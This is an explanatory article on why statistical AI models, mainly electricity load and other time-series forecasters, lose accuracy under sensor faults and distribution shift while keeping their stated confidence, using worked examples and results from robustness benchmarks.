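# Why AI systems fail on poor or changing data and stay confident when wrong

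## How AI models learn from data, and what reliability means

Most AI systems in use today are statistical models, which are mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called parameters. A computer tunes the parameters until the function's outputs match a large collection of past examples. Power companies use these models to forecast demand, hospitals use them to flag patients who may be getting worse, and the language models behind chatbots are statistical models too. They often work very well on inputs that resemble the examples. When an input is faulty, or the world has changed since the examples were collected, their accuracy tends to drop. Often users can't detect the drop from the output, because the confidence that comes with the answer stays as high as before.

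The US standards institute NIST applies a long-standing engineering definition of reliability to AI in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision. A reliable item performs as required, without failing, for a given time and under given conditions. Because reliability depends on the conditions specified, a forecasting system can be reliable on good data in an ordinary year and useless in a strange one. NIST uses a separate term, robustness, for the ability to maintain performance across many circumstances, including ones the designers did not foresee.

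### Fitting a model and testing it

In an imaginary example, a model forecasts the load on an electricity substation, which is the power that flows through the substation to the surrounding homes and businesses, for each hour of the next day. Its inputs are recent load readings and the temperature. Real models like this are common. The open-source package OpenSTEF forecasts congestion at thousands of grid locations for the Dutch network operator Alliander, according to LF Energy's *OpenSTEF* page. In *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes*, Triebe, Passow and colleagues (2025) describe a similar forecaster they built with MISO, which operates a grid that spans 15 US states. Their forecaster uses the last 15 days of load, a temperature forecast, seasonal patterns and holidays.

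To fit such a model, engineers collect training data: for each past hour $i$, the inputs $x_i$ and the load $y_i$ that followed. The model turns $x_i$ into a forecast $f(x_i)$. A common measure of how badly it does is the mean squared error,

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)^2 .$$

Because the errors are squared, one miss of 20 megawatts (MW) counts as much as four misses of 10 MW. The computer changes the parameters in small steps, each in a direction that lowers this average. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) explain in *Machine Learning*, a review for physicists, that the ideal result of this process, the function with the lowest possible expected squared error, returns the average outcome for each input. The ideal forecast for a freezing Monday evening is therefore the mean load on freezing Monday evenings. The model can learn to make this forecast without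 a theory of heating or households, and training does not give it one.

A flexible enough model can also overfit, which means it drives its training error towards zero by memorising chance patterns in the data and then does badly on new hours. The standard guard against this is to hold back some examples, the test data, and measure the error on those. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Triebe and colleagues fitted their model to the years 2018 to 2020 and tested it on the first nine months of 2021. For whole utility zones, its forecasts were off by about 4% of the load on average, compared with 9.5% for a simple method that repeats past load.

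On its own test data, the imaginary substation's model makes errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 MW. Its mean squared error is therefore 100, and the square root of that, 10 MW, is roughly the size of a typical error. This is the model's clean error, because the test inputs are undamaged.

What does the 10 MW say about next year? Suppose inputs and outcomes come from some joint distribution $p(x,y)$, a description of how often each combination occurs. If the test hours are independent draws from $p$, their average error approaches the expected error under $p$:

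$$R_p(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\bigl[(y - f(x))^2\bigr].$$

If the hours in which the operator uses the model (the deployment data) also come from $p$, the test score is a sound prediction of later performance. If they come from another distribution $q$, the relevant number is $R_q(f)$, which testing on $p$ does not measure. Adding more test hours from $p$ only makes the estimate of $R_p(f)$ more precise. Testing on a later period, as Triebe and colleagues did, brings the test closer to real use, but it can only detect changes that had happened by September 2021.

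### Faulty data and a changed world

The deployment data can go wrong in two quite different ways, and the difference decides the remedy.

A data fault is an error in the recorded input while the physical process stays the same. *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* (2025), which covers the equipment that protects power grids, lists sensor failures, communication problems and hardware limits as the usual sources. OpenSTEF's *Intro to Energy Forecasting* adds late measurements and incorrectly configured meters. Suppose the thermometer at the substation sticks at 5 °C. A cold front lowers the temperature to −10 °C, people turn up their heating, and the load reaches 110 MW. The model still receives 5 °C and forecasts 80 MW, which would be reasonable for a mild evening. Given the true temperature, its forecast would have been close to the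 actual load. The remedy is to replace the thermometer. Retraining the model on the bad readings would make its forecasts worse once the new thermometer was in place.

A distribution shift is a difference between the statistics of the training data and those of the deployment data. When it comes from the world rather than from the instruments, there may be nothing to repair. Researchers sort shifts by splitting the joint distribution into factors, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) does:

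$$P(x,y) = P(y\mid x)\,P(x) = P(x\mid y)\,P(y).$$

In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes while $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. This happens at the substation in an unusually harsh winter, when customers respond to cold as they always did but there are many more cold hours. Suppose very cold hours made up 2% of the test data, and the model's typical error in them was 20 MW because it had seen so few. They were too rare to raise the overall typical error of 10 MW by much. If such hours now make up 30% of the winter, the same model's mean squared error rises from 100 to about 186, and its typical error from 10 MW to nearly 14 MW.

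Label shift means that $P(y)$ changes while $P(x\mid y)$ stays fixed. It is easiest to see with a yes-or-no outcome. Let a second model give the probability that the load will exceed the transformer's limit. Overloads are rare, so the engineers fill half the training data with them. Some pattern of inputs is four times as common before an overload as before a normal hour. On the balanced data, the right probability for that pattern is $4/(4+1)$, or 80%. In service, where overloads occur in only 2% of hours, Bayes' theorem gives

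$$P(\text{overload}\mid x) = \frac{4 \times 0.02}{4 \times 0.02 + 0.98} \approx 7.5\%.$$

The model still outputs 80%. Duarte and colleagues warn of this effect of balanced training sets, and note that anyone who knows both sets of frequencies can correct for it with the same theorem.

Concept drift is a change in $P(y\mid x)$. For example, after households near the substation install rooftop solar panels, the substation has to deliver 15 MW less at noon in June than it did before at the same temperature. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* calls concept drift perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, because $P(y\mid x)$ is what a supervised model is trained to estimate.

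The textbook definition of concept drift also holds $P(x)$ fixed, but it rarely stays fixed in practice. The solar panels also lower the recent load readings, which are among the model's inputs, so $P(x)$ changes along with $P(y\mid x)$. A stuck thermometer can look like concept drift because the records show heavy loads at what appears to be 5 °C. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the usual comparison of $P(y\mid x)$ is not even well defined where training and deployment inputs do not overlap. If the training data contain no hour below −15 °C, there is no earlier relation at −20 °C to compare with the new one. A reading of −20 °C is then an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data, but the model will still return a number for it.

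### Stated confidence and how to check it

Many models attach a probability to each answer. Calibration is the agreement between that probability and the actual frequency: of all the answers a model gives at 90%, nine in ten should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by stated confidence, compares the share of correct answers in each bin with the average confidence there, and weights the gaps by the size of the bin. In the notation of *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025),

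$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr| .$$

Suppose the overload model has given 100 answers. For 60 of them, its average confidence was 90% and 48 were correct (80%), a gap of 0.10. For the other 40, its average confidence was 60% and 26 were correct (65%), a gap of 0.05. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$.

ECE can be misleading. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that a bin can hide errors in opposite directions. If answers given with 82% confidence are right too often and answers given with 98% confidence are not right often enough, a bin that holds both may show no gap between confidence and accuracy. The estimate is also biased and depends strongly on the number of bins, according to *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026). *A comprehensive review of classifier probability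 calibration metrics* (2025) notes that it falls as the sample grows, even when the model's calibration stays the same. ECE values are comparable only when they come from the same bins and similar amounts of data.

Even a perfectly calibrated model's confidence may not show which of its answers are wrong. A model that is right in 90% of cases and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it is equally confident in its right and wrong answers. Telling them apart also requires discrimination, which means higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured both properties in 15 language models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, that carried out multi-step tasks with software tools. Calibration had improved noticeably in the newer models. Discrimination had generally improved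 on simulated customer service but not on a set of open-ended research tasks, where some of the most recent models did worse than their predecessors. Over the same period, accuracy had risen much faster than overall reliability, a score that also covers consistency from run to run and robustness to faults and rewording.

For a forecast of a quantity such as load, confidence is usually expressed as a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. If errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, 90% of them lie within 1.64 standard deviations of the mean. If the substation's forecast errors have a standard deviation of 10 MW, its 90% interval is the forecast plus or minus about 16.4 MW, so a forecast of 100 MW has a range of 83.6 to 116.4 MW. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval, which should be about 900 of every 1,000 hourly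 outcomes for a 90% interval.

Operators act on these limits. In an example from OpenSTEF's *Probabilistic Forecasting*, an operator sets reserves based on the level that load should stay below 95% of the time. If that level is too low, the grid runs short more often than planned, and if it is too high, the operator pays for reserves it doesn't need. A very wide interval always achieves good coverage, so forecasters also want intervals to be narrow, as long as the coverage holds.

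In practice, the width of the interval comes from past errors. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, observed that intervals tend to be too narrow because forecasts of new data are often worse than the fit to old data would suggest. That is a reason to take the 10 MW from test hours, never from training hours. Quantile regression, a more flexible method that Triebe and colleagues used, fits the limits themselves to the data. For the upper limit of a 90% interval, it penalizes each megawatt of load above the limit 19 times as heavily as each megawatt below it. Minimizing the total penalty leaves 5% of the training hours above the limit. The interval can then be wider on some days than on others, but the model still learns from past data which days those are.

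### Noise and ignorance

Part of the substation's 10 MW would remain however much data the model had, because a bakery may fire up its ovens early or a football match may run into extra time. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. More examples of the same kind do not reduce it, but new measurements can, as *JUCAL* (2026) points out. With the bakery's schedule, for example, the model could predict that part of the noise. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about the process itself. A model that has seen only six hours below −15 °C has little basis for a forecast at −16 °C, and data from another cold winter would help a great deal.

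The two kinds of uncertainty correspond roughly to terms in a standard breakdown of expected squared error, which Duarte and colleagues derive. One term is the noise in the outcomes, and another is the variance between models fitted to different training sets, which is large where data are thin. The third, bias, comes from wrong assumptions in the model and does not fit neatly under either label. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that two categories are too few for all the purposes researchers use them for, and that different authors use the words in different ways. The split is still useful for choosing a remedy. It also shows a weakness in the substation's interval of plus or minus 16.4 MW, which reflects the average spread of errors over the test hours and does not widen at −16 °C, where epistemic uncertainty is greatest.

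On the evening of the stuck thermometer, the forecast was 80 MW, with a 90% interval of 63.6 to 96.4 MW, and the load was 110 MW. The thermometer fault explains why the forecast was 30 MW too low, but it does not by itself explain why the interval was no wider than on an evening with good data. Quantile regression would not necessarily have helped, because it would also have received 5 °C and returned the width that suits a mild evening. A different forecaster might have made the same 30 MW error with an interval of 40 to 120 MW, and the operator would have known to be careful. Whenever such a model fails without warning, we therefore need to explain both why the output became wrong and why the stated confidence did not fall with it.

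## How faulty input data produces wrong forecasts

The stuck thermometer ruined the substation's forecast even though the relation the model had learned was still correct. The size of the error from such a fault depends on the shape of the fault and how heavily the model relies on the affected readings.

### What can go wrong before the data reach the model

A sensor measures the physical quantity, a logger timestamps each reading, a network transmits it, and software fills any gaps before the data reaches the model. Each step can introduce errors. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart-home sensors, separates faults that shut a sensor down from faults that leave it running but delivering wrong numbers. The second kind is usually more dangerous for a forecaster, because the wrong numbers often look plausible.

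*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg et al., 2026) sorts faults by their effect on the recorded series. Value faults change the readings themselves. A drifting sensor moves away from the true value, an attenuated one records only a fraction of it, a noisy one adds random scatter, and a spike is a single extreme reading. Sensor drift is unrelated to concept drift. In *Tureis*, drift means a deviation that grows over time, whereas Windmann and colleagues simulate it as a constant offset. The difference hardly matters for a sensor that drifts over months, because a model given only four days of history receives an almost constant error.

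Timing faults attach values to the wrong times, for example when a clock runs slow or records arrive late. Suppose readings of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 are stretched to half speed, so the model receives 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. Every number is plausible, but the rise looks half as steep as it was.

Availability faults remove information, as when a sensor sticks at its last reading or a power cut leaves a gap in every channel at once. Live systems often fill gaps by repeating the last valid reading, so the model receives a flat line in both cases. Engineers can add an input that marks known gaps, but it won't mark a stuck sensor unless a separate fault detector has caught the problem.

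### How an input error becomes a forecast error

For a linear forecaster, the effect of a fault takes one line of algebra. Let the forecast be a weighted sum of past readings, $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$. If reading $i$ is wrong by $e_i$, the forecast moves by

$$\Delta f = \sum_i w_i e_i .$$

One simple forecaster for the substation's load repeats the newest reading, so that reading has a weight of 1 and the others have a weight of 0. Another averages the last 24 readings, each with a weight of 1/24. A 60 MW spike in the newest reading moves the first forecast by 60 MW and the second by only 2.5 MW. If every reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 MW, the noise in the first forecast also has a standard deviation of 10 MW, while averaging reduces it to $10/\sqrt{24}$, or about 2 MW, in the second.

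Averaging does not reduce an offset. If the load meter reads 15 MW too high all day, both forecasts will be 15 MW too high, because the weights in each add up to 1. Neural networks are not linear, but for small input errors the same sum holds approximately, with $w_i$ replaced by the network's sensitivity to each reading.

Many modern forecasters contain a processing step that passes a constant offset in the input straight into the forecast. They subtract the mean of the input window, predict the deviation from it, and add the mean back. Suppose the substation's load has averaged 100 MW over the window and the network predicts that the next value will be 5 MW above average. The forecast is 105 MW. If the meter reads 15 MW too high throughout the window, the mean becomes 115 MW, but the deviations stay the same. The network again predicts 5 MW above average, and the forecast is 120 MW. The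 network cannot correct the 15 MW error because the subtraction removes every trace of it from the network's input.

Reversible instance normalization (RevIN), a popular version of this step, also divides by the window's standard deviation and multiplies by it afterwards. With $m$ for the mean, $s$ for the standard deviation and $g$ for the network, the forecast is

$$f(x) = m + s\,g\!\left(\frac{x-m}{s}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad f(ax + c) = a f(x) + c \quad\text{for any } a > 0 .$$

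A meter that reads 40% low therefore produces a forecast that is 40% low. If the meter sticks for the entire window, $s$ falls to nearly zero and the forecast is a flat line at the stuck value. A fault that begins halfway through the window has a less predictable effect. For example, a 15 MW offset that begins there raises the mean by 7.5 MW and leaves a false step in the normalized data, so the forecast depends on how the network has learned to respond to steps.

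On clean data, the substation's forecaster had a mean squared error of 100, with errors that averaged zero. The 15 MW offset adds a constant error, which raises the mean squared error by $15^2 = 225$ to 325 and the typical error from 10 MW to 18 MW.

Engineers accept this weakness because window normalization lets the forecast follow real changes in load without retraining. If a new housing estate adds 15 MW to the load, the forecast rises by 15 MW, as it should. A false 15 MW increase in the input data raises the forecast by the same amount, because the normalized window contains no information that distinguishes a false change from a real one.

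### How much accuracy forecasters lose

Windmann and colleagues built SensorFault-Bench, a standard test for comparing forecasters under such faults. It uses four hourly datasets: fine-particle pollution at a station in Beijing, the power output of one turbine at the Penmanshiel wind farm, seven measurements from an electricity transformer, and road occupancy from 862 freeway sensors around San Francisco. Every model receives 96 hours of history. It forecasts one quantity six hours ahead for the pollution and turbine data, and every channel 96 hours ahead for the transformer and traffic data.

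The test damages the input history but keeps the true future as the target, so any extra error comes from the fault. The eight scenarios are the four value faults, two timing faults (stretching and compressing), stuck sensors and missing data. A severity between 0 and 1 sets the strength of each fault. At full severity, drift shifts a channel by 0.75 of its standard deviation, a spike adds 7.5 standard deviations, and a stuck sensor freezes for nearly the whole window. Higher severity also affects more channels, up to half of them, but missing data always affects all channels. The severity is random for each of 10,000 test windows, so the scores average over mild and severe faults.

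The degradation ratio of a model under scenario $p$ is its error on faulted inputs divided by its clean error. The worst-case form takes the largest of the eight ratios, because a good average could hide one serious failure:

$$D_p = \frac{\text{MSE}_p}{\text{MSE}_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad D_w = \max_p D_p .$$

The table gives each model's clean error, its error under its own worst scenario, and the ratio of the two. Errors are in squared standard deviations of the forecast quantity.

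| Forecaster | Beijing pollution | Wind turbine | Transformer | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (repeats past values) | 0.353 → 0.477 (1.35) | 0.389 → 0.514 (1.32) | 0.634 → 0.817 (1.29) | 1.270 → 1.537 (1.21) |
| DLinear (linear) | 0.329 → 0.536 (1.63) | 0.340 → 0.428 (1.26) | 0.438 → 0.548 (1.25) | 0.684 → 0.806 (1.18) |
| GRU (recurrent network) | 0.281 → 0.352 (1.25) | 0.346 → 0.368 (1.06) | 0.664 → 0.707 (1.06) | 0.726 → 0.932 (1.28) |
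| ModernTCN (convolutional network) | 0.301 → 0.452 (1.50) | 0.336 → 0.397 (1.18) | 0.462 → 0.562 (1.22) | 0.575 → 0.728 (1.27) |
| TSMixer (simple layered network) | 0.359 → 0.414 (1.15) | 0.353 → 0.443 (1.26) | 0.475 → 0.555 (1.17) | 0.631 → 0.814 (1.29) |
| PatchTST (transformer network) | 0.338 → 0.465 (1.38) | 0.354 → 0.426 (1.20) | 0.431 → 0.566 (1.31) | 0.453 → 0.759 (1.68) |
| Chronos-2 (foundation model) | 0.349 → 0.429 (1.23) | 0.401 → 0.466 (1.16) | 0.496 → 0.718 (1.45) | 0.602 → 1.150 (1.91) |

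Most of the losses in accuracy are moderate, partly because the scores include mild faults and because most scenarios leave at least half of the channels intact. But the best model on clean data is often not the best during a fault. On the traffic data, PatchTST has by far the lowest clean error, but ModernTCN has lower error than PatchTST when faults occur. On the wind turbine data, ModernTCN and DLinear slightly beat the GRU when the data is clean, but the GRU is clearly better under faults. In both cases, an operator who chose a model by clean error alone would have had higher error during faults, though not by a huge margin.

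The ratio can also be misleading because it depends on the clean error. On the traffic data, the naive forecaster's ratio is only 1.21, but its clean error is so large that its error under faults is twice PatchTST's. When Windmann and colleagues changed the transformer task to forecast only the oil temperature, six hours ahead, the worst-case ratios rose to between 5.6 and 7.5, but the errors under faults, 0.11 to 0.16, were far lower than any in the table. This task is very easy with good data, and the clean error is only about 0.02, so a small absolute increase multiplies it several times.

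Retraining the same model can change its sensitivity to faulty data while barely changing its error on clean data. Windmann and colleagues trained PatchTST on the pollution data three times, with different random starting points and searches over its settings. The clean error stayed between 0.330 and 0.338, but the worst-case ratios were 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35. They then examined 14 versions from the run with the 3.46 ratio, all with clean validation errors within 3% of the best. Four versions, which shared a wide internal layer and a fast learning rate, were highly sensitive to spikes and had an average ratio of 2.39. The other ten averaged 1.33, and clean error did not distinguish the two groups.

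The most damaging fault depends on the task. Noise was usually the worst for pollution and turbine forecasts, while stuck sensors or missing data were the worst for transformer and traffic forecasts. When models forecast only the transformer's oil temperature, value faults became the worst for nearly all of them, at both short and long horizons. This suggests that the number of forecast channels matters more than the horizon, at least for that dataset. One plausible reason is that a model forecasting every channel must also forecast the frozen ones.

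Chronos-2 is a time-series foundation model, a forecaster pretrained on many series and applied to new ones without further training. It did about as well as repeating the last value on the pollution data, and worse than that on the wind turbine data. On the transformer and traffic data, its error on clean data was respectable, but it had the largest degradation ratio of all seven models. Stuck sensors degraded its forecasts most. Windmann and colleagues suggest that a model without training on the task has to infer from context whether a flat line means a calm process or a broken sensor, but their results do not isolate this cause. Chronos-2 was the only foundation model they tested, and they did not test it with an explicit signal that a sensor had failed.

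### Training methods meant to resist faults

If engineers can foresee the faults, they can try to prepare the model for them. Windmann and colleagues tested seven methods for doing this on the five architectures they had trained themselves. They compared each model with an otherwise similar one that lacked the method, and repeated the comparison with three random seeds.

Randomized training adds random noise to the training inputs. For a linear forecaster and independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the effect on the training error is exact:

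$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(y - b - \textstyle\sum_i w_i (x_i + \varepsilon_i)\bigr)^2\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - f(x))^2\bigr] + \sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2 .$$

The extra term grows when a few readings carry most of the weight, so training spreads the weight over many readings, as in the 24-hour average. This limits the damage from noise and spikes but gives no comparable protection against an offset, whose effect depends on the sum of the weights. DLinear, the linear model in the test, matched the formula's prediction on the pollution data, where noise was the fault that harmed it most. Its worst-case ratio fell from 1.63 to about 1.31, while its error on clean data rose by only 0.003.

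Adversarial training is more aggressive. At each step it finds the small change to the inputs, within a fixed limit, that raises the error most, then trains the model on the altered inputs. The version tested searched for these changes with projected gradient descent (PGD). Averaged over the architectures, both PGD and randomized training lowered the worst-case ratio on the pollution and wind-turbine data with every seed. PGD lowered it by 0.14 to 0.34 on the pollution data and by 0.03 to 0.10 on the turbine data. On the traffic data, where the main problem was missing data, PGD raised the ratio slightly with every seed. Randomized training raised the average error on clean pollution data by 0.02 to 0.03.

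Fault augmentation trains the model on artificially damaged histories. To keep the test fair, the training faults resembled the eight test faults but did not match them, for example bursts of lost data packets in place of one long gap. Augmentation lowered the ratio on the traffic data with all three seeds, by 0.01 to 0.04. On the pollution and turbine data, it helped with some seeds and did harm with others. Training on simulated faults did not reliably help even with closely related ones, which suggests it may not help reliably with real faults that nobody has simulated.

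Ensembles, which combine the forecasts of several models, gave the most consistent gains, though these were mostly small. They lowered the average error on clean data for all four datasets with every seed, and the error on faulty data in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and seed. An ensemble can't recover the true reading if all its members receive the same false one.

RevIN lowered the clean error on the transformer and traffic data, but on average it raised both the degradation ratio and the error under faults on every dataset and with every seed. For the GRU on the wind turbine data, RevIN barely changed the clean error (from 0.346 to 0.347) but raised the error under the worst fault from 0.368 to about 0.50. Ratios rose under drift and stuck sensors on all four datasets, which is consistent with the 15 MW offset calculation. Windmann and colleagues give the same explanation but note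 that their comparisons do not prove it.

None of these methods repairs the input. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (2026) criticizes the benchmarks on this point and examines which changes to a model's architecture could restore the accuracy lost when sensors fail.

### A much more dramatic result, and how far to trust it

In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported losses of a very different size. They tested 21 models on six datasets: four from electricity transformers, one of electricity use with 321 channels, and one of weather. Each model received 336 time steps and forecast the next 96. A scoring rule placed the faults where they should reduce accuracy most, rather than at random. Such places included points near a change of trend and stretches whose removal would strongly alter a reference model's forecast.

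There were four fault modes, each at five levels of difficulty:

- A time-warped shock is a short event, such as a spike, that also appears at the wrong time.
- A dependency fracture gives several related series a common event with false delays, strengths or signs, so that each series looks normal on its own.
- Regime-transition missingness writes a new trend, level, seasonal pattern and volatility into the history from some point onwards, and deletes blocks of readings around the switch.
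- A cascading failure starts with a fault in one or more sensors and spreads into other channels, which then lose readings too.

The shock and the fracture did little harm, raising no model's median error by more than 18%. The other two modes often increased errors a hundredfold or more, and they produced all 884 cases in which the error grew at least tenfold. TimesFM, a foundation model, had the second-lowest error of the 21 models on clean inputs, at 0.516, but its average error on faulted inputs was 162.7. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, had a mediocre error of 0.733 on clean inputs, which rose only to 0.780 under faults. Zhao and colleagues conclude that pretraining brings accuracy without robustness, and suggest that patterns learned in pretraining amplify the error when a fault changes the structure of the series.

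The test's design explains much of this contrast. The regime mode adds a change that never happened to the historical data, but the model still has to predict the original future. Zhao and colleagues group this mode with changes in the underlying process, but the real process continues as before, so it is a data fault in the sense used here. A model that follows recent data scores very badly, even though following the new trend would have been right if the trend were real. The test thus rewards models for ignoring their latest inputs, and a model that always forecast the long-run average would get a perfect degradation ratio of 1.

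The naive forecaster has learned no patterns and only repeats the last value, yet its error rose about a hundredfold, from 1.238 to 129.5. That increase therefore measures how far the faults moved the last reading. On the standardized scale usual for these datasets, the typical displacement was about $\sqrt{128}$, or 11 standard deviations, averaged over all modes and difficulties. A simple range check in a plant's software would probably reject many such readings before they reached a model. TimesFM's error was 162.7, about a quarter higher than the naive forecaster's, and its pretraining might explain only that difference.

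The LSTM may have scored well largely because its forecasts are bounded, rather than because it can tell good data from bad. An LSTM makes its forecast from internal values between −1 and 1. The usual final layer takes a weighted sum of these values, so the forecast cannot exceed a fixed limit however extreme the inputs are. DLinear has no such limit, and its error reached 66.9 even though it does not normalize each window. Zhao and colleagues instead attribute the LSTM's score to the way recurrent networks smooth their inputs over time. Their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

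*Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (Gupta, 2026) tests models that forecast the plasma current in an experimental fusion device 100 milliseconds ahead, using a 150-millisecond window of sensor data. Corrupting the newest readings raised an LSTM's error by 212%, but raised the error of a decision-tree model that used summary statistics of the window by only 37%. This LSTM made its forecast from its final internal state, which the newest readings tend to influence most. When random readings went missing across the window, the LSTM's error rose by 57%, and filling the gaps with the last valid value removed nearly all of that increase. The same repair did little when the fault was at the end of the window. Recurrent networks are therefore not robust in general, and the position of a fault can matter as much as its size.

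Zhao and colleagues also report that the more accurate models tend to be less robust. The rank correlation between clean accuracy and robustness is −0.544, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. This result depends on how robustness is measured. Their robustness ranks use each model's median percentage increase in error, and the same added error is a larger percentage when the clean error is low. N-BEATS had the lowest clean error and FEDformer one of the highest. Faults added similar absolute error to both, 21.1 and 23.2, but the ratios relative to clean error were 54.6 and 22.6. The median also ignores extreme cases. It ranks the naive forecaster fourth in robustness, despite its hundredfold average increase in error, and the foundation model Moirai tenth, although Moirai had the third-highest average error under faults of the 21 models. When models are ranked by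 average error on faulted inputs instead, the correlation with clean error, computed from the published averages, is about 0.05, which means there is almost no relation.

Several findings hold despite these objections. The models' ranking on clean data closely matches their ranking under brief, local faults (rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.95), but gives almost no information about their ranking under large, lasting faults (0.03 and 0.06). The three foundation models (TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai) did worse on average than copying the last value, and Chronos-2 was the most fragile model on two of the four datasets in SensorFault-Bench, where the faults were much milder. These results are fair evidence of a weakness in such models when nobody has adapted them to the task. However, the figure of 162.7 mostly reflects the size of the fault the researchers chose to inject.

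### How often such faults occur in practice

Both benchmarks inject simulated faults into real series, one at a time, and neither estimates how often the faults occur. Windmann and colleagues say their scores cannot certify a system as safe and operators need to validate a model against recorded faults from their own plant. Zhao and colleagues leave large-scale field tests to future work. However, recent records show that faults of these types are common.

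*Minimum-Sufficient Knowledge and Computation for Wind Energy Predictive Analysis* (2026) used 2024 records from the Kelmarsh and Penmanshiel wind farms. Only five of Penmanshiel's fourteen turbines had usable data in that release. The raw files repeated each time step about forty times. One turbine's recorded wind speed jumped to 60 metres per second within forty minutes, which was identified as a fault because no neighbouring turbine recorded anything similar. Comparison with neighbouring turbines also confirmed that the other high readings were real. Even the curated series in SensorFault-Bench had gaps in the values to be forecast, lasting up to 24 hours for the Beijing pollution and more than 13 hours for the turbine's power.

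Gupta measured the natural gaps in data from 300 experimental runs at the fusion device. The instrument that measures plasma density was missing 15% of its data on average, and up to 42.5% in a single run. Another instrument had matching gaps in every run because both depended on the same trigger to start recording. The plasma current, which the control system needs in real time, was never missing. Simulated faults in randomly chosen channels do not reproduce this pattern, in which a single cause removes several related inputs together. Operators most need the forecast just before the machine loses control of the plasma, but Gupta notes that sensors in such machines tend to fail then, when the plasma is most unstable, because heat and electromagnetic bursts degrade them.

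*Validated Data Onboarding for AI Demand Forecasting on U.S. Building Meter Data* (Liang, 2026) collects broader figures for electricity meters, most of them from studies made before 2025. Deployed smart-meter systems are typically missing 3% to 4% of their readings, but a British research panel did not receive 17% of the half-hourly readings it expected. The same panel flagged about 9% of the daily readings it did receive as probably recorded in the wrong unit. People who checked 1,413 building meters by hand labelled 1.7% of the readings as anomalous. Rates differ so much between systems that no single figure would suit a new plant.

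Faults also get into the training data, where they distort what the model learns. Liang trained forecasters on a year of hourly data from twelve US buildings and planted faults in 108 of the 105,408 training rows, about one in a thousand. Some of these readings were a hundred times too large, as if the unit had changed. The error of a widely used tree-based method rose by 86% on later data that contained no planted faults. One model served all twelve buildings, so a fault at one building could also worsen the forecasts for the others. After software detected and repaired the faults, the error fell back to its level without them.

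Liang's first attempt at such a repair made forecasts 25% worse than leaving the faults in place. Its rules removed 22,033 rows, of which only 19 contained planted faults. One meter recorded in such coarse steps that its readings often stayed the same for hours, so the rule for stuck sensors discarded 98% of its readings for the year. The rules also discarded night readings from offices that really were idle. The second version set thresholds for each meter from that meter's own history. In a test with more planted faults, it found every missing, negative and wrong-unit reading, but only 68% of the readings from stuck meters.

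## Why patterns learned from past data stop holding

A forecasting model can also fail when every meter and thermometer works. The new conditions may be outside the range of its training data, the model may have relied on a cue that helped predict the outcome only in that data, or the relation between inputs and outcome may have changed.

### Extrapolation

Take another imaginary substation, in a city with hot summers. Its engineers fit a straight line to one winter of data, with temperatures $T$ between −5 and 15 °C:

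$$\text{load} = 150 - 2T .$$

A straight-line forecast of electricity load fits the winter well, when each extra degree reduces heating by 2 MW. It gives 150 MW at 0 °C and 120 MW at 15 °C. In July the temperature reaches 35 °C and the line gives 80 MW, but air conditioning raises the true load to 130 MW, so the forecast is 50 MW too low.

The city has not changed since the winter, and its residents would have used their air conditioners in January too if it had been 35 °C. This is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. Suppose the true load falls to 110 MW at 20 °C and then climbs to 130 MW at 35 °C. Below 20 °C this curve matches the straight line, so both have the same error on every winter hour, and testing on held-back winter data cannot show which is right. The forecast at 35 °C depends on the form of the model. A decision tree, which returns a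 constant for each range of inputs, would repeat its forecast for the warmest winter hours, about 120 MW. That is much closer to the true load than the straight line's forecast, but only because the true load happens to climb back to about that level.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained the AI weather model FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015, after removing every sample with a strong tropical cyclone (roughly Category 3 and above). They used it to forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The model did about as well on ordinary weather and weaker storms as a version trained on all the data, but its forecasts of the Category 5 storms were too weak. A cyclone's central pressure falls as it strengthens, and the forecasts barely went below 980 hectopascals, while the threshold for Category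 5 was 970. When the researchers started the model from a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. The output gave no sign of the error. A shortage of data does not explain the failure, because a version trained with a random quarter of the samples removed did about as well as the full one.

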